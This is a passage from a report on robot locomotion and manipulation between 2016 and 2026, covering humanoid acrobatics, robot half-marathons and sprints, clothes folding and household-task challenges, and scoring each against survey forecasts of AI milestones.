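
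$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}\left(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the robot, $a_t$ the policy's command and $f^{\text{sim}}$ the simulator. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the correction reduces the commands to the legs, so the simulated robot jumps lower, as the real one does. The policy then trains further in this more realistic simulator and learns to compensate. On the real robot, the policy runs without the correction because the motors are already weak. Swift's designers had already used flight recordings to make their drone simulator more realistic.

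During data collection, the violent movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so the team settled for 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints, which the simulator modelled worst. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick. For a basketball player's celebration on one leg, which was not among the recorded movements, it fell from 159 to 112 mm.

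Liao and colleagues got good results without this step. They modelled the motors carefully, kept the joints fairly soft and randomized only a few properties, such as friction and the position of the torso's centre of mass. The same settings worked for every movement, whereas earlier teams had often tuned theirs for each one. They also concentrated training on the parts of a recording where the robot failed most. Policies for three-minute recordings then succeeded within 10,000 rounds of training, but without this focus they could not get past cartwheels and spinning jumps even after 30,000.

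The team then tested 29 difficult clips on a real G1, which did two cartwheels in a row and jumps with a full turn in the air. The tracking policy ran on the robot's own processor, without motion capture. Liao and colleagues believed nobody had shown these movements on a humanoid before, "with the possible exception of Boston Dynamics Atlas". The robot still failed occasionally when it misjudged its own position, for instance while getting up from the ground.

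### Choosing a movement by sight

A tracking policy performs the movement someone has selected, whether or not it suits the surroundings. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) points out that even trackers trained on huge motion collections typically need a human operator or a prepared recording to specify the movement. A robot doing parkour has to choose the movement itself and start it on the correct foot.

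Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, had only a few seconds of human recording for most stunts. They multiplied this material with motion matching, a technique from video games. To join a run to a vault, the program searches the last few steps before the recorded take-off for the frame $i$ that best fits the current movement:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \|\hat{x} - x_i\|^2$$

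where $\hat{x}$ describes the current feet, speed and intended path, and $x_i$ describes the same things in the recording. Starting 3.9 metres from the obstacle might lead to a take-off from the left leg, and starting at 4.8 metres to one from the right. Thousands of such combinations can teach a policy to time its approach.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate expert for each stunt, then a single policy whose only visual input came from a depth camera. Imitating the experts was not enough for climbing and vaulting. Imitation learning penalizes a push that is slightly too weak as much as one that is slightly too strong, though only the stronger push gets the robot over the wall. The team therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the robot for clearing the obstacle.

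The real G1 climbed a 1.25-metre wall, 96% of its own height, and vaulted obstacles at about 3 metres per second. It also spent 60 seconds crossing a course of several obstacles and adapted when people moved them. A person still supplied the desired speed and direction, but the policy selected whether to step, climb, vault or roll, choices that Atlas's engineers had marked on its map in 2021.

*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) divides the work the same way. A person steers a G1 over rough ground by remote control, and the policy computes the joint movements on the robot's own computer from depth images of just 32 by 18 pixels.

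### Two Spring Festivals

Unitree's humanoids performed in 2025 and 2026 at China's Spring Festival Gala, which is televised to a huge audience every Lunar New Year. In 2025, robots in floral coats twirled handkerchiefs and walked between formations. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) called those routines "somewhat stiff".

On 16 February 2026, dozens of robots performed martial arts with children. According to Unitree Robotics' *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), they vaulted over tables, did repeated flips on one leg and a backflip off a wall, and changed formation at up to 4 metres per second. For the highest flips, custom-built launchers threw the robots 2 to 3 metres into the air, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The robots controlled only the somersault and the landing.

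Unitree called the performance "fully autonomous", but the robots controlled only how they carried out each move. The choreography was fixed beforehand, with movements timed to the music to within a tenth of a second, and a central system coordinated the robots. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* reports that engineers had been preparing since November. During the show, the robots located themselves by combining laser scans with proprioception, and corrected their positions as they moved. They also had to keep their balance and adjust their steps to clear the tables. With its fixed sequence of moves, the show resembled Atlas's 2021 routine more than it did the parkour of Wu and colleagues.

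The contrast between the two shows probably exaggerates one year's progress, because the 2025 show was well short of what a laboratory could do at the time. Gao and colleagues published their results in February 2025, within weeks of the handkerchief dance, and their G1 could already jump 1.5 metres forward and turn 180 degrees in the air. The clearest change over the year was in reliability, because Unitree could now risk acrobatics with dozens of robots on live television, although a failure rate can't be estimated from one broadcast.

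### What cheaper robots contributed

Zhuang and colleagues argued that Atlas's expensive hardware and the enormous engineering effort involved kept others from reproducing its parkour. They used a low-cost robot, the A1, as did Cheng and colleagues, who describe ANYmal as much more expensive. The A1's cheap hardware caused problems because its motors responded late and imprecisely and its camera delivered only about ten images a second. Learning helped because researchers could train a policy in simulation with delays and noise, whereas a planner that relies on an exact map would fail.

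As with the earlier walking robots, hardware alone can't explain the results. Zhuang and colleagues tested the manufacturer's model-based controllers on the same A1, and the learned policy did better at every skill. For the gala, however, Unitree used more powerful joint motors and sturdier limbs as well as new software, so nobody can tell from the two shows how much the hardware and software each contributed.

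Low prices probably had their biggest effect by letting more people attempt this work. The four humanoid projects described above, those of Gao, Liao and Wu and *Hiking in the Wild*, all used the G1. Wu and colleagues retargeted their recordings with a tool from earlier G1 research and trained their experts with Liao and colleagues' method only months after it was published. Atlas was a research platform that Boston Dynamics did not sell, so its progress depended on that company's engineers.

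### Were the acrobatics early?

Atlas's backflip surprised people. IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* records that its reporter at first took the video for computer animation. But the reporter gave no date by which they had expected a backflip, and the surveys of AI researchers had no question about jumping, climbing or flips.

Even with a forecast, its accuracy would depend on the wording. "A humanoid does a backflip" came true in 2017, "a humanoid that anyone can buy learns acrobatics in simulation" around 2025, and "a humanoid sees an obstacle and decides to vault it" perhaps in early 2026. A forecast of 2021 for "robot acrobatics" would be about four years too late by the first wording and four or five years too early by the other two.

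In 2021 Scott Kuindersma, who led the Atlas team, said he found it hard to imagine a world 20 years later without capable mobile robots that move gracefully and reliably and work alongside people. That makes 2041 the latest date for robots that do useful work as well as move with agility. He would still be right if they arrived in 2030, so his prediction could prove too optimistic but not too pessimistic. The reverse is true of Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" dates.

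## Two-legged running, 2021 to 2026

Two-legged running is the only fast-improving kind of robot locomotion with survey forecasts to check against results. All three of Grace's surveys asked when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets.

### From Oregon to Beijing

Cassie is a pair of legs with a small torso and knees that bend like an ostrich's. Oregon State University's *Cassie the robot* reports that in 2021 Cassie covered 5 km of the university's campus in 53 minutes 3 seconds on a single battery charge. Resets after two falls took about six and a half of those minutes. The first fall happened because a computer overheated, and the second because the robot had to turn at too high a speed. Excluding the resets, Cassie averaged about 1.8 metres per second, which is slow for a jogger.

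Cassie next set a Guinness World Record for speed, running 100 metres in 24.73 seconds on 11 May 2022, according to CBS Sports' *Oregon State's bipedal robot, Cassie, sets Guinness World Record in 100-meter dash* (2022). Lundeberg reports in *Bipedal robot achieves Guinness World Record in 100 metres* (2022) that the robot started from a standing position and returned to one without falling. Alan Fern, an Oregon State computer scientist who worked on Cassie, said that starting and stopping were harder than running.

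In April 2025 the Beijing district of E-Town held a half marathon for humanoids, and only 6 of the 21 robots finished. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that many fell repeatedly, lost their heads or spun out of control. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games that August, a Unitree robot won the 1,500 metres in 6 minutes 34 seconds. Quartz's *China's robot Olympics just ended* describes sprinters falling on their faces at the start and handlers jogging in to reset frozen robots.

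At the second half marathon, on 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds while steering itself. Another Lightning, which a person steered remotely, took 48 minutes 19 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that the next two self-steering robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes. These four robots, all made by Honor, beat the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had run in Lisbon the month before.

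At the opening ceremony of the second Games in August, a new version of Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). Robots of the same model then ran 8.86 seconds on 25 August and 8.64 in the next day's final (Associated Press, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again*, 2026). Lightning had also beaten Bolt's time, running 9.32 seconds in a practice race (Majumdar, *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*, 2026).

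These runs fulfilled a forecast by Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, that a humanoid would run 100 metres in under 10 seconds. But Wang sells humanoids, so he had an interest in making an exciting prediction. His sprint forecast also has little bearing on a 5 km race, where heat and battery charge matter much more.

| Date | Robot | Distance | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cassie | 5 km | 53:03 | 1.6 m/s |
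| May 2022 | Cassie | 100 m | 24.73 s | 4.0 m/s |
| April 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| August 2025 | Unitree robot | 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 3.8 m/s |
| April 2026 | Lightning, self-steering | Half marathon | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| April 2026 | Lightning, remotely steered | Half marathon | 48:19 | 7.3 m/s |
| August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 10.6 m/s |
| August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

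Both 1,500-metre times come from Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. Human record holders average 10.4 metres per second over 100 metres but only 7.3 over 1,500, because muscles tire. The robots, which slowed much less, were about 11% faster than the human record over 100 metres and 45% faster over 1,500.

### Legs, cooling, control and navigation

A runner's speed is step length multiplied by steps per second. At three steps a second, for example, Lightning's 7 metres per second would need steps of about 2.3 metres. Cassie's developers tried a wide range of combinations and found that the best one at each speed was close to what humans use, although they hadn't copied it from people. Fern described this in a radio interview (DiCarlo, 2022, *OSU's Guinness World Record-setting robot makes strides for machine learning*).

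Honor's engineers modelled Lightning's proportions on elite runners, giving it legs about 95 cm long on a body about 1.7 metres tall. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, describes the rest of the design in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). The fastest robots have huge motors at the hips and knees, a lean torso, arms just big enough to help with balance, and very light shins and feet.

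Light feet save energy because each time a foot hits the ground and stops, the robot loses roughly the kinetic energy of the moving part, $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$. A shin and foot weighing 2 kg and landing at 2 metres per second lose about 4 joules per step, and halving the weight halves the loss. The robot also needs less torque to swing a light leg forward, so it can take more steps per second.

Ding considers heat the greater obstacle over long distances. A motor produces torque by drawing current, and the current heats its windings:

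$$P_{\text{heat}} = I^2R = \left(\frac{\tau}{k_t}\right)^2 R$$

Here $I$ is the current, $R$ the resistance of the windings, $\tau$ the torque and $k_t$ the torque the motor produces per ampere. Doubling the torque quadruples the heat. In a ten-second sprint, the motor's metal can absorb that heat. Over 50 minutes, the robot has to get rid of heat as fast as it produces it, or the motors will fail.

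Many humanoids can't run a whole race without resting. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Unitree's G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes of rest. Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its smartphones, and one of its engineers said the system could cool the robot's joints continuously throughout the race.

The control method had probably changed much less. Cassie learned to run through reinforcement learning and domain randomization in simulation, which gave it the equivalent of a year's practice in a week. According to *Scientific American*, robots like Lightning probably use the same technique. "There's no scientific advance in that aspect of the problem," Fern told the magazine. He credited the improvement since 2025 to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

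The number of entrants rose from about 20 teams to 102 in a year, which reflects the amount of investment. Of the 102 teams, 47 finished (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026, *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*).

Navigation also improved in a limited sense. Cassie had no cameras, and a person steered it by remote control. In the 2026 half marathon, 38% of the entries steered themselves, and the organizers multiplied the times of the others by 1.2. The fastest remotely steered robot had an adjusted time of about 57:59 and lost to the fastest self-steering robot.

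The robots that steered themselves don't seem to have been less likely to finish. If the 38% applies to the 102 teams, about 39 ran without a human pilot, and 18 of those finished (46%). Of the other 63, 29 finished (also 46%). But all the robots ran on a dedicated course that had been mapped and rehearsed. Fern compares this "specialized autonomy" to early self-driving cars that could only stay in their lane.

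By August, some designers had gone further in building for speed alone. Scott Walter, who analyses robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science (*Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026) that the record-setting robots had no hands or wrists and fewer joints in the shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles. This made them lighter and simpler to coordinate. The sprinters also couldn't stop, whereas Cassie, though nearly three times slower, had to finish its sprint standing up. Several of the sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish. Staff sprayed some with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers.

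### Scoring the 5 km milestone

Grace and colleagues asked about a 5 km race against the world's best runners. None of the races above was one, so the forecast has to be scored on the half marathon.

Lightning's 50:26 is 3,026 seconds for 21.1 km. At that pace, 5 km takes

$$3026 \times \frac{5}{21.0975} \approx 717 \text{ seconds},$$

or 11 minutes 57 seconds. Joshua Cheptegei ran 5,000 metres on a track in 12:35 in 2020, and Berihu Aregawi ran 5 km on the road in 12:49 in 2021. To match the robot's pace, a human would have to improve on Cheptegei's time by 38 seconds.

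The average could mislead if Lightning ran most of the course slowly and a short part extremely fast, but only to a limited extent. If it had covered the last 1.1 km at 11.6 metres per second, the speed of August's fastest sprint, the first 20 km would have taken about 2,931 seconds. At least one of the four 5 km stretches would then have taken 12:13 or less, which is still faster than both human times. The later 1,500-metre result also suggests that a robot could beat the human times over 5 km, since robots have now beaten the human record at both a shorter and a longer distance.

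Humans and robots ran in separate lanes on a closed course. A strict judge could object to both conditions, but they seem minor. Although Lightning never had to overtake a person, the milestone's description doesn't require running in a crowd, and human sprinters also race in separate lanes. Cities close their streets for human races too.

A better objection is that handlers helped the robot. Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the end of the race, and people helped it up, which could get a human runner disqualified. But the race was more than four times as long as the survey's 5 km, and Lightning's time included the delay. It had very probably run 5 km faster than any human well before it fell.

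The definition of "feasible" resolves most of the remaining questions, because it only requires that a leading lab could reach the milestone within a year, not that anyone staged the race. A company whose robot can hold a winning pace for 21 km could very likely win over 5 km. Honor had such a robot in April 2026, so with the one-year allowance the milestone was feasible by about April 2025, when the best humanoid in Beijing was running at a pace of 38 minutes for 5 km.

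| Forecast | Median date | Scored by the April 2026 race | Scored by feasibility, about April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, fixed probabilities | 2026 | On time | About 1 year early |
| 2016, framings combined | Early 2028 | About 2 years early | About 3 years early |
| 2022, Alexander's tabulation | 2032 | About 6 years early | About 7 years early |

The result is unremarkable compared with the 2016 forecasts. The fixed-probabilities group gave the race a 10% chance of being feasible within 5 years and a 90% chance within 20, and its 50% date was almost exactly April 2026. Even the combined forecast, which predicted a wait of nearly twelve years, was off by only two or three.

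The 2022 forecast was clearly too late. Respondents expected a wait of about ten years, but it lasted less than four. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) records that the survey closed on 3 August. The university didn't publicize Cassie's sprint until that autumn, so it can't have influenced them, but they could have known about a robot that took 53 minutes to cover 5 km and fell twice.

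Given that evidence, 2032 was a defensible answer. Between Cassie's 5 km and the Beijing half marathon of April 2025, average speed over long distances rose from 1.6 to 2.2 metres per second, or about 9% a year. At that rate, robots would have matched Aregawi's pace in about 2037. The two races are too different to give a reliable trend, but anyone who extrapolated from them in 2025 would have predicted a date more than a decade too late. The 2022 respondents predicted an earlier date, but it was still too late.

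Respondents to this survey had to ignore whether anyone would choose to make the effort, so the difficulty of foreseeing so much Chinese investment doesn't excuse their forecasts. If Fern is right that the improvement came from engineering and money rather than new science, a rich lab might have managed it even before 2025, in which case the 2022 forecast was even further off. The poor results of the 2025 race don't rule this out, because those teams may have had far fewer resources than a leading lab.

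The average wait fell by about 3.5 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Because the second survey came about a year later, this moves the expected date about 2.5 years earlier. If the median moved by a similar amount, it was around 2029 or 2030, and the robots would have been three or four years early. The size of the surprise therefore depends heavily on which group of researchers made the forecast. The most accurate group answered in 2016, before Cassie existed, which suggests that its accuracy was partly luck.

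### Is a fast robot a capable one?

Rodney Brooks called the half marathon "just a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to racing horses against cars. He has argued for nearly a decade that people confuse performance with competence. When a person runs a half marathon, onlookers can reasonably infer that the runner has good balance, can see where they are going and can cope with a crowd or a pothole, but they can infer very little about a robot beyond the run itself. Brooks pointed out that Lightning had a mapped course and a support crew, and had shown no ability to run safely near people. He said a robot that could run safely in a crowd would be amazing, but that robots were "nowhere near that".

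The races support his factual claims. The half-marathon champion ran into a barricade, and the fastest robot over 100 metres couldn't stop. Fern is less dismissive and accepts that the robots were autonomous for their task. He would have found it scientifically interesting if a robot placed somewhere unfamiliar had crossed a busy market without hitting anyone, but no robot in the race attempted this.

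Jonathan Hurst, who led Cassie's development and co-founded Agility Robotics, thinks such criticism sets a high bar, "like looking at the first cars and being like, 'It doesn't fly'". He sees the race as a sign that the field is now big enough for the hard work to begin. That work is far from finished at his own company, which has spent much of the past two years making its humanoid, Digit, safe to use in warehouses and still keeps its deployed robots in enclosures, away from workers.

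One fault in Agility's robots appeared only after thousands of steps and would never have come up in a race. In a few robots, a circuit board bent slightly with use until crouching disconnected a cable. Each time this happened, the leg failed and the robot fell. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Counting from Cassie's 5 km run, that would put the deployment of learned two-legged running in 2031 or later.

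None of this changes the score, because Grace and colleagues asked only about a race, not about when a robot could run safely among people or do a day's work. Forecasters who expected a robot to win the race in 2032 were wrong, even if the winning robot can do little else. Excusing them for that reason would mean changing the question after the answer was known.

Brooks's distinction does affect how to interpret the early result. Some respondents may have imagined a fast, general-purpose humanoid and given a later date because such a machine is harder to build. But the race milestone requires only two legs, so engineers could build a machine that did nothing except run. The LEGO milestone in the same survey rules out specialized hardware. If the race milestone had done the same, Lightning would probably not have qualified, and the milestone might still be open.

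## Hands and household tasks, 2016 to 2026

By December 2026 robots were getting close to the surveys' laundry milestone of matching a clothing-shop employee in quality and speed. They still seemed far from being able to build any given LEGO set with general-purpose hardware.

### A hand trained in simulation

In 2018, robot hands seemed to be keeping up with robot legs. That year Minitaur learned to gallop, and *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) described a five-fingered robot hand that could turn a block on its palm to a requested orientation. The hand had 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control.

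The training method was much the same as for walking robots: reinforcement learning in simulation, with domain randomization. The program varied the masses of the hand and block by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%. A pool of 384 computers produced about two years of simulated practice every hour. At each step, the reward was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle in radians between the block's current and requested orientations. The policy also earned 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. No orientation is more than half a turn from another, so turning the block could earn at most about 3.1 points per target. A drop therefore cost more than the policy could earn from two complete targets.

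On the real hand, cameras located the block and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. The team didn't use the hand's touch sensors because their readings would have been hard to simulate. The policy learned several grips that people use, though for delicate ones it tended to use the little finger, which has an extra joint on this hand.

In simulation, the policy typically reached 50 targets in a row, the most the test allowed. On the real hand, the median was 13. OpenAI ran the same policy again a year later, after changing the hand and its surroundings, and the median fell to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports both medians.

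In their own project, the team trained the same hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the solution, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. Nobody could simulate the cube's friction and flexing accurately, so the team automated domain randomization. Training started with a single fixed simulation, and the program widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

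The team tested the best policy ten times on a sequence of 26 quarter turns, the most any scrambled cube can require. The policy completed the sequence twice, and in six trials it got far enough to solve a cube that needs 15 turns. The success rate for a typical scramble was therefore probably between 20% and 60%. The cube in these trials contained sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the policy used cameras for those angles instead, it got halfway twice and never finished.

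In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand could manipulate a Rubik's Cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe. But its best policy had trained for months on that one object and usually failed on the hardest scrambles. Two years later, a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, trained in 20 minutes.

### Learning from people

Most later progress in manipulation came from human examples. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). A person steers the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, often by moving a second copy of the robot, and repeats this hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. In its simplest form, training minimizes

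$$\sum_t \left\|\pi(o_t) - a_t\right\|^2$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded at step $t$, $a_t$ is the person's command and $\pi(o_t)$ is the policy's. Nobody has to write a reward or simulate a crumpled towel. However, the robot can't learn to do anything its operator can't do by remote control, and the operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

Training a policy this way on one task does not teach it any other, so researchers began with networks already trained on huge amounts of text and images. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model it had trained to produce robot actions directly. Such systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

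Knowledge from text and images is not enough by itself. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained two models on the same household tasks. The model that had already learned from a large collection of robot data succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a standard vision-language model without that data never completed a task.

### How GEN-1 learns a task

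GEN-1, which the company Generalist released in April 2026, learns mostly from people rather than robots. The company has recorded more than half a million hours of ordinary physical activities using low-cost devices that people wear. A large network trains first on these recordings, which contain no robot data.

Engineers teach the network a particular job, such as folding a cardboard box, by collecting about an hour of data from a robot and training the network further on it. The network has to adapt to the robot's body and the job at the same time. Reinforcement learning then improves its performance, so the robot can end up doing the job faster than the people who demonstrated it.

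The network turns what the robot senses into movements in real time, and it can recover from some mishaps that nobody demonstrated. When a washer slipped in the robot's grip during one car-parts task, the robot could put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to shift its grip, or use its other hand.

Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for a network trained only on the task. These averages match the figures for just three jobs: folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while the previous model and one from Physical Intelligence each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a newsletter, points out that box folding is the company's only comparison in which a rival clearly attempted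 the same task.

GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. A robot with a true success rate of 96.6% would manage that about one time in twenty, so GEN-1's rate is probably higher, unless the company filmed many runs and showed the best. The company doesn't say how long each shirt took, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 succeeds less than 99% of the time on some tasks.

### Can a robot fold like a shop employee?

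Robots could fold clothes years before 2026, but very slowly. MPR News (2022) reported in October that SpeedFolding, a two-armed system from American and German researchers, folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with 93% success. Earlier systems had managed three to six an hour.

Progress over the next few years was mainly in reliability and variety. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research organization Epoch AI, reports that a robot from the company Dyna folded about 40 shirts an hour, hardly faster than SpeedFolding. But Dyna's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A model from Physical Intelligence folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen.

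The company XYZ has the fastest garment-folding time. According to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026), XYZ cut the time per item from about 50 seconds to about 25 in September 2026, with a 96% success rate. The robot calculates its next movement while carrying out the current one. It moves quickly between grasps and slows down to grip or release the fabric.

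The longest recent towel-folding run is by the French company Gobano. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, reports that the company's robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help, with a 99.5% success rate.

| Robot | Items | Seconds per item | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedFolding, 2022 | Crumpled garments | 90–120 | 93% | MPR News |
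| Dyna, by February 2026 | Napkins | About 100 | 99.4% | Rivière and Denain |
| Dyna, by February 2026 | Shirts | About 90 | Not given | Rivière and Denain |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | T-shirts | Not given | 86 in a row | Generalist |
| XYZ, September 2026 | Clothes | About 25 | 96% | Financial News |
| Gobano, December 2026 | Towels | Not given | 99.5% | Nikitas |

None of these reports compares a robot with a shop employee folding the same clothes, which is the test the milestone describes. MPR News cites a dry cleaner's estimate that a person needs about 20 minutes to fold a load of laundry. If a load contains 30 items, that is 40 seconds each, which is slower than XYZ's robot. But a shop employee who folds clothes for a living should be much quicker than someone folding at home. If a practised employee takes 10 to 15 seconds to fold a T-shirt, which seems plausible, the robot is about half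 as fast.

Published comparisons with human speed also need care. Dyna's napkin robot reportedly worked at about 60% of human speed. It folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, which implies that a person would need about a minute per napkin. Either the folds were elaborate, the run included long pauses, or the 60% figure is too high. Rivière and Denain estimate that other companies' robots are about five times slower than people on towels, at least ten times slower on jeans, and about twenty times slower on an inside-out T-shirt.

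Quality is even harder to judge. XYZ says its faster robot folds about as neatly as before, but the company doesn't yet have an objective measure of neatness. The check on Dyna's towels is better evidence because the robots were doing commercial work, but a towel is a simple rectangle. When a reporter for heise watched Dyna's robot at a trade show in January 2026, it folded garments into perfect rectangles but sometimes needed five tries to grab a corner.

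So no robot has publicly met the laundry milestone, almost five years after the median date in the combined 2016 forecast. The milestone may already be "feasible", which requires only that a well-funded lab could reach the standard within a year. XYZ would need to roughly double its speed again, and Generalist nearly tripled its speed at folding boxes from one model to the next. But clothes are less predictable than boxes, and the robot would have to match an employee on a shop's whole range, including jeans and buttoned shirts.

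### Can a robot build any LEGO set?

The best evidence on robots' general ability to assemble objects from instructions concerns furniture. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain considered whether a robot could build an IKEA dressing table it had not trained on, taking no more than four times as long as a person. The closest attempt they describe is a robot from Berkeley that holds planks in place while a human puts in the screws. It works with one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles.

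LEGO is easier in some ways, since it needs no screwdriver and the milestone has no time limit. One robot in the same assessment plugged in four kinds of computer connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. At that pace, a 500-piece set would take less than four hours. The greater difficulty is the huge range of small parts covered by "any LEGO set". The robot has to find each part, pick it up in the right orientation and press it on without breaking what it has already built.

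Errors would also accumulate. If a robot places each of 500 bricks correctly 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish fewer than one set in a hundred. To finish half the sets, it would need to place each brick correctly 99.86% of the time. A robot that noticed and fixed its errors could finish as many with a lower success rate per brick. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which is reliable enough, but it was repeatedly packing the same blocks, not following instructions to assemble a set.

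The LEGO milestone is therefore very probably unmet, though the evidence is mainly that robots were still far from assembling furniture in February 2026. No comparable evidence suggests that the milestone is close.

| Forecast | Laundry | LEGO |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, framings combined | Start of 2022: almost 5 years late so far | Late 2024: about 2 years late so far |
| 2016, Alexander's tabulation | 2021.5: about 5.5 years late so far | 2026: just due |
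| 2019, fixed probabilities | Late 2029: not yet due | Late 2028: not yet due |
| 2022, Alexander's tabulation | 2027: not yet due | 2027: not yet due |

The 2019 survey's IKEA chair milestone is also late. Its median forecast was about mid-2025, but the task rating from February 2026 shows that robots were still far from achieving it. Three manipulation milestones have now reached or passed their earliest median forecast dates without a public success.

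### Fifteen chores in three months

A more recent forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Holson was disappointed by the robot games in Beijing and published 15 household challenges in five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The tasks included opening doors, turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter, using a key and washing a greasy pan. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to complete a task on its own in one uncut video, taking no more than ten times as long as Holson did.

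He chose tasks that he thought current methods couldn't do. Folding towels and T-shirts suits a robot with simple grippers and no sense of touch, because the work needs little force and only a few centimetres of precision. Most of his tasks seemed to require more than that.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson, who built the test, says he expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within two months, silver and gold ones over the next six, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. Robots completed nearly all of them in three months. An IHMC Robotics robot had gone through a door with a round knob by mid-October, and another company's robot rolled up matched socks. Physical Intelligence completed most of the remaining tasks by 22 December, after collecting less than nine hours of data for most tasks.

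*Scientific American* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total appears to include an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, which broke the rules. The company didn't count the orange as a success, which leaves ten tasks on its list. With the door and the socks, robots had completed 12 of the 15, though not always as Holson had described them.

Holson wanted to drop a keyring into the robot's hand and have the robot line up the right key without putting the keyring down, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table. Some of the robots were also fixed in place. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a follow-up post with harder challenges, Holson lists his original key task as still not done, along with the orange, the dress shirt and a self-closing push door. The push door task probably remains undone only because nobody tried it, since Physical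 Intelligence had already completed the harder pull door.

For the dress shirt task, the robot has to fix an inside-out sleeve, hang the shirt up and fasten a button. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt this because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Holson's original forecast that the task was 3 to 10 years away could still be right.

A medal is also weak evidence of reliability. A robot with an average success rate of 52% has about a 97% chance of producing at least one good video in five tries. Some readers suspected that the cleaning robots mostly waved a sponge around, so Holson's new list includes cleaning up a ketchup spill without leaving any residue. He told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots fail, and that each step towards general ability seems to take about ten times as much data.

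Even so, Holson was clearly surprised. He had thought that wiping glass or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, and that keys and socks would require many-fingered hands. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." Physical Intelligence used cameras and simple pincers. A camera near the fingertips can show the rubber and the object bending, which gives the policy an indication of the force. Holson also cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

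### Eleven tasks on one scale

Holson's tasks show what a robot can do once. Rivière and Denain rated 11 manipulation tasks by how close robots were to doing them reliably, considering success rates, speed, cost and performance in new places.

| Rating, February 2026 | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|
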